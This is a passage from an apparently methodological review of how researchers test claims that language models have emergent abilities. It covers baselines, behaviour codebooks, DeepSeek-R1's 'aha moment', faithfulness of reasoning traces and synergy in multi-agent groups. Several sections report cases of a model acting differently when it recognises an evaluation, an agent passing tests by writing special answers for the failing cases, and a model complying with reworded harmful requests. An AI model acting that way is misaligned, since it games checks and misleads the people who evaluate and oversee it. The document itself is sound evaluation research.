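Researchers could estimate how much rewording itself lowers accuracy by also rewording questions written after the model's training data ended. Suppose that rewording lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% on old questions and from 70% to 66% on new ones. The model can't have memorised the new questions, so the 4-point drop estimates the effect of rewording alone. The other 6 points of the drop on old questions would then come from memorisation. This method is safer than comparing 90% with 70% directly, because the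 new questions may just be harder. *Test of Time* (2025) describes that kind of before-and-after comparison as another common check.

A third check is to have the model fill in a missing *wrong* option in a multiple-choice question. The exact wording of a wrong option usually doesn't follow from the question, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen it before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on three leading models, which succeeded far less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks. They still succeeded sometimes on the new questions, perhaps because the options in some of them followed a pattern. The success rate on established benchmarks should therefore be compared with the rate on new questions rather than with zero.

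### Architecture alone

An untrained language model produces gibberish, so it is of little use as a baseline for ordinary test scores. It is a useful baseline for probes, because a probe may learn a task without much help from the network.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) asked whether pre-training alone teaches a network to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia articles, froze their main layers, and trained only the word vectors and a simple output layer to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" For the baseline, they did the same with networks whose main layers still had random weights. They also fine-tuned all of each pre-trained network to see how well it could do. Scores, out of 100, measure the overlap between predicted and correct answers.

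The largest network scored 44.7 when frozen, 26.1 with random weights and 65.8 after full fine-tuning. Griffiths and Musolesi summarise such results with

emergence score = (frozen − random) / (fully fine-tuned − random),

which here is 18.6/39.7, or 0.47. Without the baseline, someone might have credited pre-training with all 44.7 points, although 26.1 of them were available without it.

A lower score in a larger network doesn't necessarily mean that pre-training taught it less. From the smallest network to the largest, pre-training's contribution rose from about 12 to 19 points, but the score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 because fine-tuning's contribution rose faster.

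### An ability already present

Three baselines can show that an ability appeared earlier or is more widespread than it seems. Earlier checkpoints show when it appeared, as they did for the word "wait" in OLMo-3. The base model (the model before post-training) shows what the model had already learned in pre-training. A fine-tuned smaller model shows whether the ability requires a large model.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models tested often failed to correct errors in their own output, although they could correct the same kinds of error when someone else presented them. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some of the missing corrections. The paper concludes that the ability was "latent rather than absent". If testers use such a prompt on a new model but not on the older checkpoint they compare it with, they may mistake better elicitation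 for a new ability.

Too much help causes the opposite error. Ten examples of flagged mistakes might draw out an ability that a smaller model already has, while 100,000 might teach the ability from scratch. Reporting the smaller model's score after several amounts of fine-tuning would help distinguish these cases. A score that rises sharply after a few examples suggests elicitation, and one that rises only after thousands suggests teaching, although there is no exact boundary.

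### Help from the prompt

Many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed in 2022 were found in tests with few-shot prompts, which include solved examples. To measure how much the performance depended on those examples, Lu and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks in 2023, as Berti and colleagues recount. Without examples in the prompt, the models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks. One was a quiz on Hindu mythology, which relied on memory, and the other tested grammar with nonsense words.

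Lu and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed emergent abilities came from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This seriously challenged the 2022 list, because a model that copies the method from five solved problems has shown less than one that finds the method alone. But nobody programmed in-context learning, and small models do it poorly. The result therefore replaced many claims of emergence with the single claim that in-context learning is emergent, which it did not refute.

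Their account also had to explain instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow requests and often succeed without examples. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, trained 90 such models and compared them with their base models. Without examples, the base models scored close to guessing, but with examples they tended to do well on the same tasks as the instruction-tuned models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the pre-training data limit both kinds of model. This correlation supports a common origin, but it can't show that tuning adds nothing, because two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even if one is 20 points higher on every task.

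The original finding is less relevant to newer models, at least in mathematics. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that solved examples no longer helped strong open models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models, but did help older or weaker ones, including LLaMA2-7B. Part of the apparent benefit to strong models came from a grading error. Common test software took the last number in a response as the answer, but models without examples often put the answer in a box and kept writing. When Cheng and colleagues graded the boxed number instead, the models did at least as well without examples in most comparisons.

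The newer study doesn't refute Lu and colleagues, because all its models were instruction-tuned and may have seen in training the kind of examples that used to be in the prompt. A test without examples rules out help from the prompt, but only inspecting the training data can rule out help from examples there.

### People as a baseline

Human scores can show that a test is solvable and how hard it is, but only if readers know who took it and under what conditions. They don't rule out any of the explanations in the table. For example, a model can outscore people by memorising the answers.

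*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks with questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit.

To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues tested 153 people on 960 questions. In the hardest condition, participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Their average accuracy was 67% in the hardest condition and 81% in the easiest, and on one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the hardest condition and 6 in the easiest, so whether a model was "superhuman" often depended on instructions that most reports leave out.

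For comparisons with AI, Kang and colleagues recommend the easiest condition, in which people see the question together with the image, as models do. They don't treat its result as the limit of human ability. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, their participants scored 61%, against a published human score of 99%. The two tests differed in their questions and answer options, and people who can't zoom in may be unable to see the detail.

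Participants should also match the claim being tested. A random sample of adults suits the claim that a model outperforms most people, while a claim about expert ability requires experts. Having more participants makes the average score more precise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 10 people has a standard error of 4.7 points, and the average of 100 people has one of 1.5. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

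Motivation is harder to report. People who receive a fixed fee earn the most per hour by answering quickly, and unlike a model, they can get bored. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) told participants to spend at least two minutes on each question, let them search the web and answer "I don't know", and forbade AI assistants. Kang and colleagues used attention checks, and 84 of their 100 main online participants passed all eight. Such checks catch people who have stopped reading, but not those who read the questions and make little effort. Paying half the participants a bonus for correct answers would show how much effort affects the score.

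### An invented claim

In an invented example, a company says its new language model has developed self-monitoring. The model flags some of its answers as possibly wrong. In a sample of 100 wrong and 100 right answers, it flags 60 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones, for a d′ of about 1.1.

Researchers adjust every baseline so that it also flags 20 of 100 right answers, so they only need to compare how many errors each one catches. Random flagging would catch about 20. A rule that flags long questions catches 55. An earlier checkpoint catches 25 of its own errors, and a smaller model fine-tuned on examples of flagging catches 55 of its own.

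The new model is clearly better than random flagging and the earlier checkpoint. Its lead over the smaller model is much less certain. The standard error of the difference between 60% and 55% is

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +19 points. The researchers would need roughly 1,500 wrong answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

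The length rule and the new model judge the same answers, so the researchers can compare the two answer by answer. This is usually more precise than an unpaired comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on a programming test with 164 problems, two models that each solve about half of them must typically differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference, but by only 8 for a paired one. If each model also attempts every problem many times, a paired comparison can detect a difference of between 2 and 4 points.

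Even a paired comparison wouldn't make the difference in the invented claim significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence for the model would be strongest if it caught all 55 errors that the rule caught, plus five more. If the two were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favour the same one is 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%. Any other overlap would be weaker evidence.

However, a similar total doesn't prove that the model uses question length. Suppose the model caught 20 of the 45 errors on short questions, all of which the rule missed, and flagged only 12 of the 80 right answers to short questions. It would have flagged 44% of errors and 15% of right answers among questions that the length rule can't tell apart. That would be good evidence that the model uses something beyond length, although the totals would still be 60 and 55. The researchers should therefore compare performance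 within groups of similar questions before they dismiss the claim.

The totals alone do not show that the company's model monitors itself, because a tendency to flag long questions would explain the result about as well. Whether the flagging is emergent depends on the definition of emergence.

| Definition of emergence | Verdict on the invented claim |
|---|---|
| Irreducible: derivable only by simulation | Open. Nobody has derived the flagging from the training procedure, but the same is true of most of the model's behaviour |
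| New and robust relative to a comparison class | New against the earlier checkpoint, but not clearly better than the fine-tuned smaller model |
| A jump with scale | No evidence. This needs models of several sizes without special fine-tuning, and two checkpoints can't distinguish a jump from steady growth |
| A failure of prediction | No evidence, because nobody recorded a forecast |
| An ability the model was not trained for | Open until someone examines the training data used after the earlier checkpoint |
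| A new internal organisation | No evidence, because all the results are behavioural |
| Synergy between parts | No evidence, because nobody measured the parts separately |

The fine-tuned smaller model shows that this level of performance doesn't require a large model. It doesn't refute a jump with scale, because Wei and colleagues' definition concerns what models can do without fine-tuning. Havlík would object to most of the table, because he thinks arguments about metrics and in-context learning don't address what emergence is.

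The company can still usefully claim that its model flags more of its own errors than it did at the earlier checkpoint.

### When to stop

A critic can always propose another baseline. If the model beats a baseline that uses only question length, it may still be responding to rare words, the subject or the number of digits. Seo and colleagues removed the shortcuts they knew about, but their small predictor still did better than guessing, so it must have been using something they had not identified.

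But this is true of every experiment, so it can't be a reason to reject all of them. A new rival explanation is worth testing if it could account for the existing results and predicts a different outcome from the original claim in a feasible experiment. For example, "it flags questions with rare words" meets that standard because researchers can compare common and rare wordings of the same question, whereas "it might be using some other cue" is too vague to meet it.

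Researchers can also cover many cues at once by training a strong predictor on everything except the information that the claim is about. For self-monitoring, that information is the internal activity of the model under test. The predictor may find cues that nobody has named, but only those it can learn.

How much testing is needed depends on how people will use the result. If the invented company only wants to choose which answers a human should check, it can use the length rule without further tests, since the rule is cheaper and does about as well on these totals. If it wants to let the model work unsupervised because the model supposedly notices its own mistakes, a wrong conclusion could have serious consequences, so the extra tests are worth running.

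Researchers should fix the list of baselines and the sample size before they see any results. Otherwise a supporter can stop testing as soon as the model outperforms the baselines, and a critic can keep adding baselines until one outperforms the model by chance.

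## Behavioural logs of a single system

A behavioural log records a system's actions in order, so it can show differences that a list of actions or a final score would miss. For example, one programming agent edits a file, runs the tests, edits the file again and submits it. Another makes both edits, runs the tests and then submits. Both perform the same four actions, and they get the same score if both programs work, but only the second tested the version it submitted.

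A log also contains failed attempts, recoveries and changes of plan, which a final score leaves out. Raw counts of these events can mislead. An agent that fixes 60 of its 100 errors has ten times as many recoveries in its log as one that fixes 6 of its 10, but both fix 60% of their errors.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, borrow the term "equifinality" for different routes to the same result. In one of their examples, two agents fix a bug so that the code passes every test. One repairs the algorithm, while the other writes in special answers for the failing cases. Suppose M(π) is the score of an agent that chooses its actions by policy π, and φ(π) is the property of interest, such as its strategy. The score fails to identify the property if two agents have equal M but different φ. A behavioural test is a function B, computed from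 the agents' logs, for which

φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) implies B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂).

This condition is too easy to meet. The complete log would usually satisfy it, since the logs of any two agents differ somewhere. A useful test must also give the same result for agents that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as how wordy they are.

Cherep and colleagues propose inferring strategies from sequences of actions, changing one feature of an environment at a time, and studying agents in groups. They want such tests to supplement benchmarks. Their paper is a research agenda with a few case studies, so most of the practical detail has to come from other work. The best-developed case is self-correction in reasoning models.

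### From a log to a rate

Researchers start with a codebook that lists the behaviours to count and the rules for recognising them. The codebook in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training a reasoning model, assigns each step to exactly one type. Verification means checking a result that the model has already computed against a known constraint. Backtracking means abandoning a failed approach for another, so going on to the next calculation doesn't count. If a check fails and the model switches approach, the check is verification and the switch is backtracking. Without such a rule, one labeller might count the episode once and another twice.

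Codebooks also depend on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) replaced backward chaining (reasoning from the goal back to the starting point) with enumeration of cases, because backward chaining wasn't relevant to its problems. Totals of "reasoning behaviours" therefore can't be compared across studies that use different codebooks.

People or a language model then label the steps, and at least two labellers should label the same sample independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

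κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of steps on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected if each had given out labels at random, at their own usual rates. Suppose a person and a model label 100 steps.

| | Model: backtracking | Model: other |
|---|---|---|
| Person: backtracking | 10 | 5 |
| Person: other | 10 | 75 |

The person and the model agree on 85 of the 100 steps. The person labelled 15% of steps "backtracking" and the model labelled 20%, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.71, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or 0.48. A model that labelled every step "other" would also agree with the person on 85 steps, but its kappa would be zero.

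A language model whose labels have a respectable kappa can still get a trend wrong. In a study by Kou and colleagues, a panel of ten annotators labelled 60 sentences from OLMo-3 without knowing which came from before reinforcement learning and which from after. By the panel's labels, the rate of revision rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. A language model that labelled the same sentences had a kappa of 0.64 with the panel, yet by its labels the rate fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. These figures imply that, among sentences the panel did not label as revisions, the model mislabelled at least 25% as revisions for the earlier checkpoint but at most 15% for the later one. A second language model, with a kappa of 0.71, found a rise, as the panel did.

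Researchers should therefore check the labels separately for each system or checkpoint they compare. Agreement between two language models is not enough, because they may share a bias. If both treat every "wait" as a revision, their kappa could be 1 while their counts are badly wrong. Human labels are the better check, though the same words can mislead people. Kou and colleagues' panel settled its labels by discussion, so nobody can calculate how often its members would have disagreed.

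The rate calculated from behaviour labels depends on the denominator. If responses grow from 500 to 5,000 tokens and the checks in each grow from one to five, checking has increased fivefold per response and halved per token. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behaviour at most once per response. This stops a few rambling responses from dominating the total, but it treats a response with one check the same as a response with ten.

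The settings must also stay the same. Temperature, for instance, controls how randomly a model chooses each token. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" about 12.7 times per thousand tokens at a temperature of 1.0, but 76.5 times at 0.6, where 29% of its responses reached the length limit.

### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes how DeepSeek's model R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without first being fine-tuned on worked examples. It was rewarded only for the correctness and format of its answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The paper also quotes part of a response in which an intermediate version of the model interrupted its algebra to write "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

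DeepSeek presented this as a skill the model developed without explicit teaching, and also as a sudden change. So the claim uses two definitions of emergence: an ability the model was not trained for, and a sudden jump during training.

The printed episode is weak evidence for either. The extract ends before the model reaches an answer, and the part of the new attempt it shows repeats squaring the model had already done. Training also produced about 5.3 million responses to choose from (512 at each of 10,400 steps), so a passage that occurs by accident once in a million responses would be expected about five times. An example like this shows that the model *can* write such a passage. To find out how often it does, researchers need to draw responses at random, by a rule fixed before anyone reads them, and report how many they examined.

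DeepSeek also counted ten "reflective" words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that their count rose five- to sevenfold during training. This may overstate the increase in reflection, because the list also includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses, and because the responses were getting longer. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a response to 65,536 tokens, and both length and performance jumped. The new limit may explain some of the spikes. Repeating the run with the old limit, and with several seeds, would help to show how much.

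*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies another possible reason for the growth in length. The training method divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the number of tokens in the response. A penalty of 1 is therefore 0.01 per token in a response of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token in one of 1,000. This favours long wrong answers over short ones, whether or not the extra text contains useful reasoning.

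Reflection was not new in R1-Zero either, since its base model already produced it. In one response, the base model wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking." The same paper found reflection in nearly all the other base models it tested, after cross-checking a keyword search against a language model's labels to reduce false detections.

### Inducing the behaviours

Counting behaviours can't establish what they contribute. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) counted instances of verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (naming an intermediate target) and backward chaining, then added these behaviours to a model that lacked them. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

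The models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B started with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. According to labels from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen used all four behaviours more often than Llama from the start, and it verified and backtracked more as its scores improved.

Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on solutions written by another language model that contained the behaviours, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, so seeing right answers did not explain the improvement. Llama stayed at about 30–35% when the reasoning in the examples was left out or replaced with placeholder text of the same length, so extra length was not enough either.

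These controls leave open whether any meaningful reasoning would have helped. In an experiment that addresses this, Gandhi and colleagues prepared two sets of mathematical texts of equal size and the same format, one rich in the four behaviours and the other almost without them. Further pre-training on the rich set, followed by reinforcement learning, brought Llama up to Qwen's level, while the same procedure with the other set led to only limited improvement. This is good evidence that the behaviours helped Llama learn, though it comes from only one game and one small model.

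The study also shows how a codebook can miss a behaviour. Early in training, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until it reached the target. A count of written verification would then fall, even though the model was still comparing results with the target.

According to Gandhi and colleagues, reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that already occur in successful attempts. If they are right, anyone who thinks reinforcement learning created a behaviour should first search a large sample of the base model's responses for rare examples. Finding none in 500 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

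### Does reconsidering change the answer?

*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight models did after their first candidate answer, and found that over 90% of reflections confirmed it. This rate is compatible with effective self-correction, because if a model's first answers are right 90% of the time, a perfect checker would also confirm 90% of them. The more informative figures are the share of wrong answers that reflection corrects and the share of right answers that it makes wrong.

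d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, analysed more than a million responses to crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o labelled each response for a change of strategy partway through, and its kappa with the majority of human labellers was 0.79 on mathematics. Changes of strategy occurred in about 6% of responses. In their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses with such a change were right 2.6% of the time and the others 16.4%.

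That comparison is misleading because about 83% of the responses with a change of strategy came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. On mathematics, 14% of responses with a change were right, compared with 33% of those without one. On crosswords, the figures were 20% with a change and 10% without. After adjustment for the problem and the temperature, the mathematics gap shrank to about 8 percentage points and the crossword difference was no longer statistically significant.

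Even the adjusted figure doesn't show that changing strategy does harm. A model may change strategy because its attempt is already going badly, just as people who visit a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't. A fairer test would be to continue the same partial solution many times, with and without a change of strategy, and compare the results.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also proposed a strict definition of an "aha moment". For a given problem, it occurs at checkpoint k if

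Pᵢ(correct) < δ₁ and Pᵢ(change) < δ₂ for every earlier checkpoint i, and Pₖ(correct | change) − Pₖ(correct) > δ₃.

The definition requires that the model failed before, rarely changed strategy before, and now does better when it changes. Only 1.8% of samples met it, and luck probably accounts for some of those. The model gave eight responses to each problem at each setting. If only one of the eight is right, and it is also the only one that changes strategy, then accuracy with a change of strategy exceeds overall accuracy by 1 − 1/8, which passes any reasonable threshold.

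Prompting the model to reconsider had a clearer effect. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each problem again with an instruction to reconsider, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on mathematics, but by only half a percentage point on crosswords. In mathematics, the second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Random variation between attempts would have produced roughly equal numbers. But the extra text in the prompt, rather than reconsidering, could explain the gain, so a neutral instruction of the same length would be a useful control.

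A model that reviews its own answer may also repeat its first mistake. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task and found that reflection raised every model's pass rate, but the models repeated the original type of failure in 85% of 567 attempts.

In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) set the probability of "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and similar words to zero in two models that had learned to reason from R1's outputs. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored higher on MMLU-Pro (41.5%, up from 38.7%) and lower on GSM8K (89.5%, down from 91.2%). Blocking ordinary words of similar frequency raised its MMLU-Pro score only to 39.4%, so most of that gain seems specific to the reflective words. The smaller model's score on AIME fell from 15.1% to 10.1%, though that test has only 30 problems.

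The larger model kept checking its work with different wording, such as "There must be a mistake in my understanding." When Yu and colleagues instead *told* it to avoid the listed words, many of its GSM8K responses no longer contained visible reflection, and accuracy fell to 87.7%. This is a hint that the checking helps even if the words don't, but the instruction also demanded a formal style, which may have had its own effects.

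### Does the text reflect the computation?

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this by cutting off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS at various points and trying to predict the final answer in three ways. They used a probe on the model's internal activity, made the model answer immediately, and had a separate language model read the text so far and state which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

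On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well almost from the start, long before it was clear from the text. In one case, the probe was over 90% confident from the beginning, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On difficult science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, at least for R1. The difference between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS.

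The rest of the text may be genuine reasoning even when the answer is predictable early, since someone who is fairly sure of an answer may still have reason to check it. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that fitted Python 2. R1 then noted that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

Boppana and colleagues also compared responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout with the rest. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of steps in the confident responses and 4.5% in the others. The paper's abstract says such steps occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's prediction, which overstates a difference of about two to one. Harder questions could also produce both lower confidence and more reconsideration, without one causing the other. The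 researchers found no consistent order between reconsiderations and shifts in the probe's prediction. For R1 on the general-knowledge questions, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift, while for GPT-OSS they tended to come before one.

Researchers should treat reasoning text as behaviour to explain, not as an account of how the model reached its answer. Claims about how it did so need further evidence, from internal measurements or from interventions such as changing a reasoning step and seeing whether the answer changes.

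This matters more if developers train on what they find in logs. Cherep and colleagues suggest turning behaviours revealed by tests into training rewards, then testing the new system on fresh data. If the reward depended on written checks, a count using the same codebook would show an improvement even if the model caught no more errors. Researchers would therefore also need to test the model with inserted errors.

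### When a system recognises a test

A system may also behave differently when its situation looks like a test, and even an accurate log of the test would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that developers can train models on data resembling public benchmarks, and that a model may refuse a harmful request but comply when the request is slightly reworded.

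Researchers can test whether a system behaves differently under evaluation by giving it matched tasks, some of which look like an evaluation and some like ordinary work. Suppose an agent tests its final code in 90 of 100 runs that mention grading, but in only 60 of 100 similar runs that don't. The 90% rate describes its behaviour under evaluation and shouldn't be used to predict its behaviour in ordinary work. The two sets of tasks must be equally difficult, and the mention of grading shouldn't change what the task asks for, or the agent may just be following different instructions.

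Behavioural tests also benefit from realistic settings. Cherep and colleagues describe software that intercepts web pages on their way to an agent and changes a single feature, such as a product's price or rating. The agent sees an otherwise normal shop, and the experimenters can attribute a change in its choices to that feature. In their shopping experiments, agents were far more sensitive than people to every feature tested.

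If the matched versions give the same result, the agent may have treated both as tests, or neither. Searching its reasoning for mentions of being tested can't settle this, because a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them. Logs from real use avoid most of this problem, but their tasks are uncontrolled and often have no known right answer. Researchers can still compare simple rates between real use and the experiment, such as how often the agent tests its final version. A large difference on similar tasks would be a reason not to generalise from the experiment.

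## Logs of groups of agents and emergence as synergy

When several agents work together, some patterns appear only when a researcher compares their logs. For example, one agent might guess high whenever another guesses low, although neither log looks unusual on its own. Riedl and Rosas want claims of emergence in AI to rest on patterns of this kind. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if it shows synergy, meaning information about an outcome that is available from the parts together but not from any one part alone.

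### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The calculation starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), with H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning X. If Y is a fair coin flip, H(Y) is 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is then 1 bit if X always matches Y and zero if X is independent of Y.

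With two sources, X₁ and X₂, information decomposition divides what they tell about Y into four parts. Each source may have unique information (Un), both may have the same redundant information (Red), and some may be synergistic (Syn), available only to someone who knows both sources:

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn.

Researchers can estimate the left-hand sides from data, but three equations can't determine four unknowns, so they need another rule. A common rule sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). The table applies this rule to four cases in which every input is a fair coin flip.

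| Case | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or: Y is 1 if exactly one input is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies: X₁, X₂ and Y are always the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND: Y is 1 if both inputs are 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pair: Y is the list of both inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the exclusive-or case, knowing one input gives only a fifty-fifty chance of guessing Y, but knowing both determines it, so the whole bit is synergy. With identical copies, either input determines Y and the other adds nothing, so the whole bit is redundancy.

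The amount of synergy in the AND gate depends on the extra rule. Riedl and Rosas work through a different method, which measures how much one can reveal about Y without revealing anything about either input on its own. The most one can reveal this way is whether the inputs differ, which gives 0.31 bits of synergy instead of 0.50.

In the last row, the rule gives one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy for two unrelated coins. This is counterintuitive because the coins have nothing in common, so each should intuitively provide one bit of unique information about the pair. This result matters for one of the tests below.

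### A score for a whole group

The number of terms in the decomposition grows so fast that Riedl and Rosas consider the full version intractable for six or more sources. For larger groups they describe a simpler score, the "practical criterion". Let V be a quantity that describes the whole group, such as the sum of its members' guesses, and let Xₖ be the state of member k. Over a delay of ℓ rounds,

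Ψ = I(V now; V after ℓ rounds) − Σₖ I(Xₖ now; V after ℓ rounds).

The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its future, and the sum adds up how well each member predicts that future on its own. Suppose ten agents each guess high or low, apparently at random, but the number of high guesses alternates between even and odd. If V records whether that number is even or odd, V predicts its next value perfectly, so the first term is 1 bit. No single agent's guess helps predict that value, so the sum is 0 and Ψ is 1 bit.

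Now suppose the ten agents are identical and swing together between high and low. The group's state again predicts the group's future perfectly, but so does each member's state. The score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits, because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times.

The score can be negative even when there is synergy. For example, if two agents jointly carry a synergistic bit and the other eight all carry copies of a second bit, the score is 2 − 8 = −6. A positive score is stronger evidence about synergy, provided the measurements are good.

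Estimates of mutual information from short logs are often too high. Over 20 rounds, simple counting finds about 0.04 bits on average between two unrelated yes-or-no signals, when the true value is zero. The score adds this error once for the group and subtracts it once for each member, so ten agents acting at random would score about −0.3 instead of zero. Researchers therefore compare the score with a null model, which they make by shuffling the logs to remove the structure they are testing for.

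### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to a guessing game. Ten agents, all running GPT-4.1, each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know how many others were playing or what they had guessed. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

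Agents do worse in this game when they all act alike. If the target is 87 and all ten guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low. If they all move to 9, the total is 90, which is too high, and they can alternate between the two forever. To reach 87 they have to make different guesses, for instance with seven agents guessing 9 and three guessing 8.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and also told agents to think about what the others might guess. Riedl calls this a theory-of-mind prompt, though it tests the effect of an instruction, not whether the model has theory of mind.

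Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 100 groups per condition, the rates were 60% for the plain prompt, 75% with personas and 71% with the theory-of-mind prompt, so prompting agents to think about others brought no visible gain over giving them personas. Riedl did not set out to show that groups beat single agents, and the game is not a test of that, since a single agent could find the number by repeatedly halving the range.

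### What each shuffle destroys

The row shuffle, one of Riedl's null models, randomly reassigns each round's ten guesses among the agents. Each round's total stays the same, but an agent that always guessed low no longer does. If a measure falls after this shuffle, it depended on which agent made which guess.

The column shuffle changes the timing of the agents' guesses, and the paper describes it in two ways. According to the main text, it shifts the agents' histories in time, which preserves each agent's own behaviour but removes the alignment between agents. According to the appendix, it cuts the game into blocks of two rounds and moves all ten agents' guesses together, which keeps the agents aligned within each block but breaks up longer sequences, including each agent's own.

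The difference matters for another of Riedl's tests, "emergence capacity". This test measures how much synergy two agents' present guesses have about the *pair* of their next guesses, then takes the median over all pairs of agents in the group. The target has the same form as the one in the last row of the table. Suppose two agents never influence each other, and each repeats its last choice, high or low, 90% of the time. Their synergy would be 0.53 bits under the redundancy measure used in the main analysis.

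A null model that shifted each agent's history separately would preserve these habits and give the same 0.53 bits, so the false synergy would cancel out. Moving blocks of two rounds instead breaks half of the links between neighbouring rounds, for both agents at once. The null model would then give only about 0.14 bits, so the two unrelated agents would appear to have real synergy.

Riedl repeated the test with the smaller-of-the-two rule, but both rules give the same answer in this case. In their later guidelines, Riedl and Rosas recommend using a second measure that can give a different result from the first, and testing the whole analysis on simple cases with known answers.

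### Fewer significant groups than chance would give

About 21 of the 600 groups (3.5%) were individually significant at the 5% level by the practical criterion, fewer than the about 30 expected by chance alone. Yet when Riedl pooled all the p-values, the combined p was below 10⁻¹⁶.

The pooling used Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

F = −2 Σ ln pᵢ.

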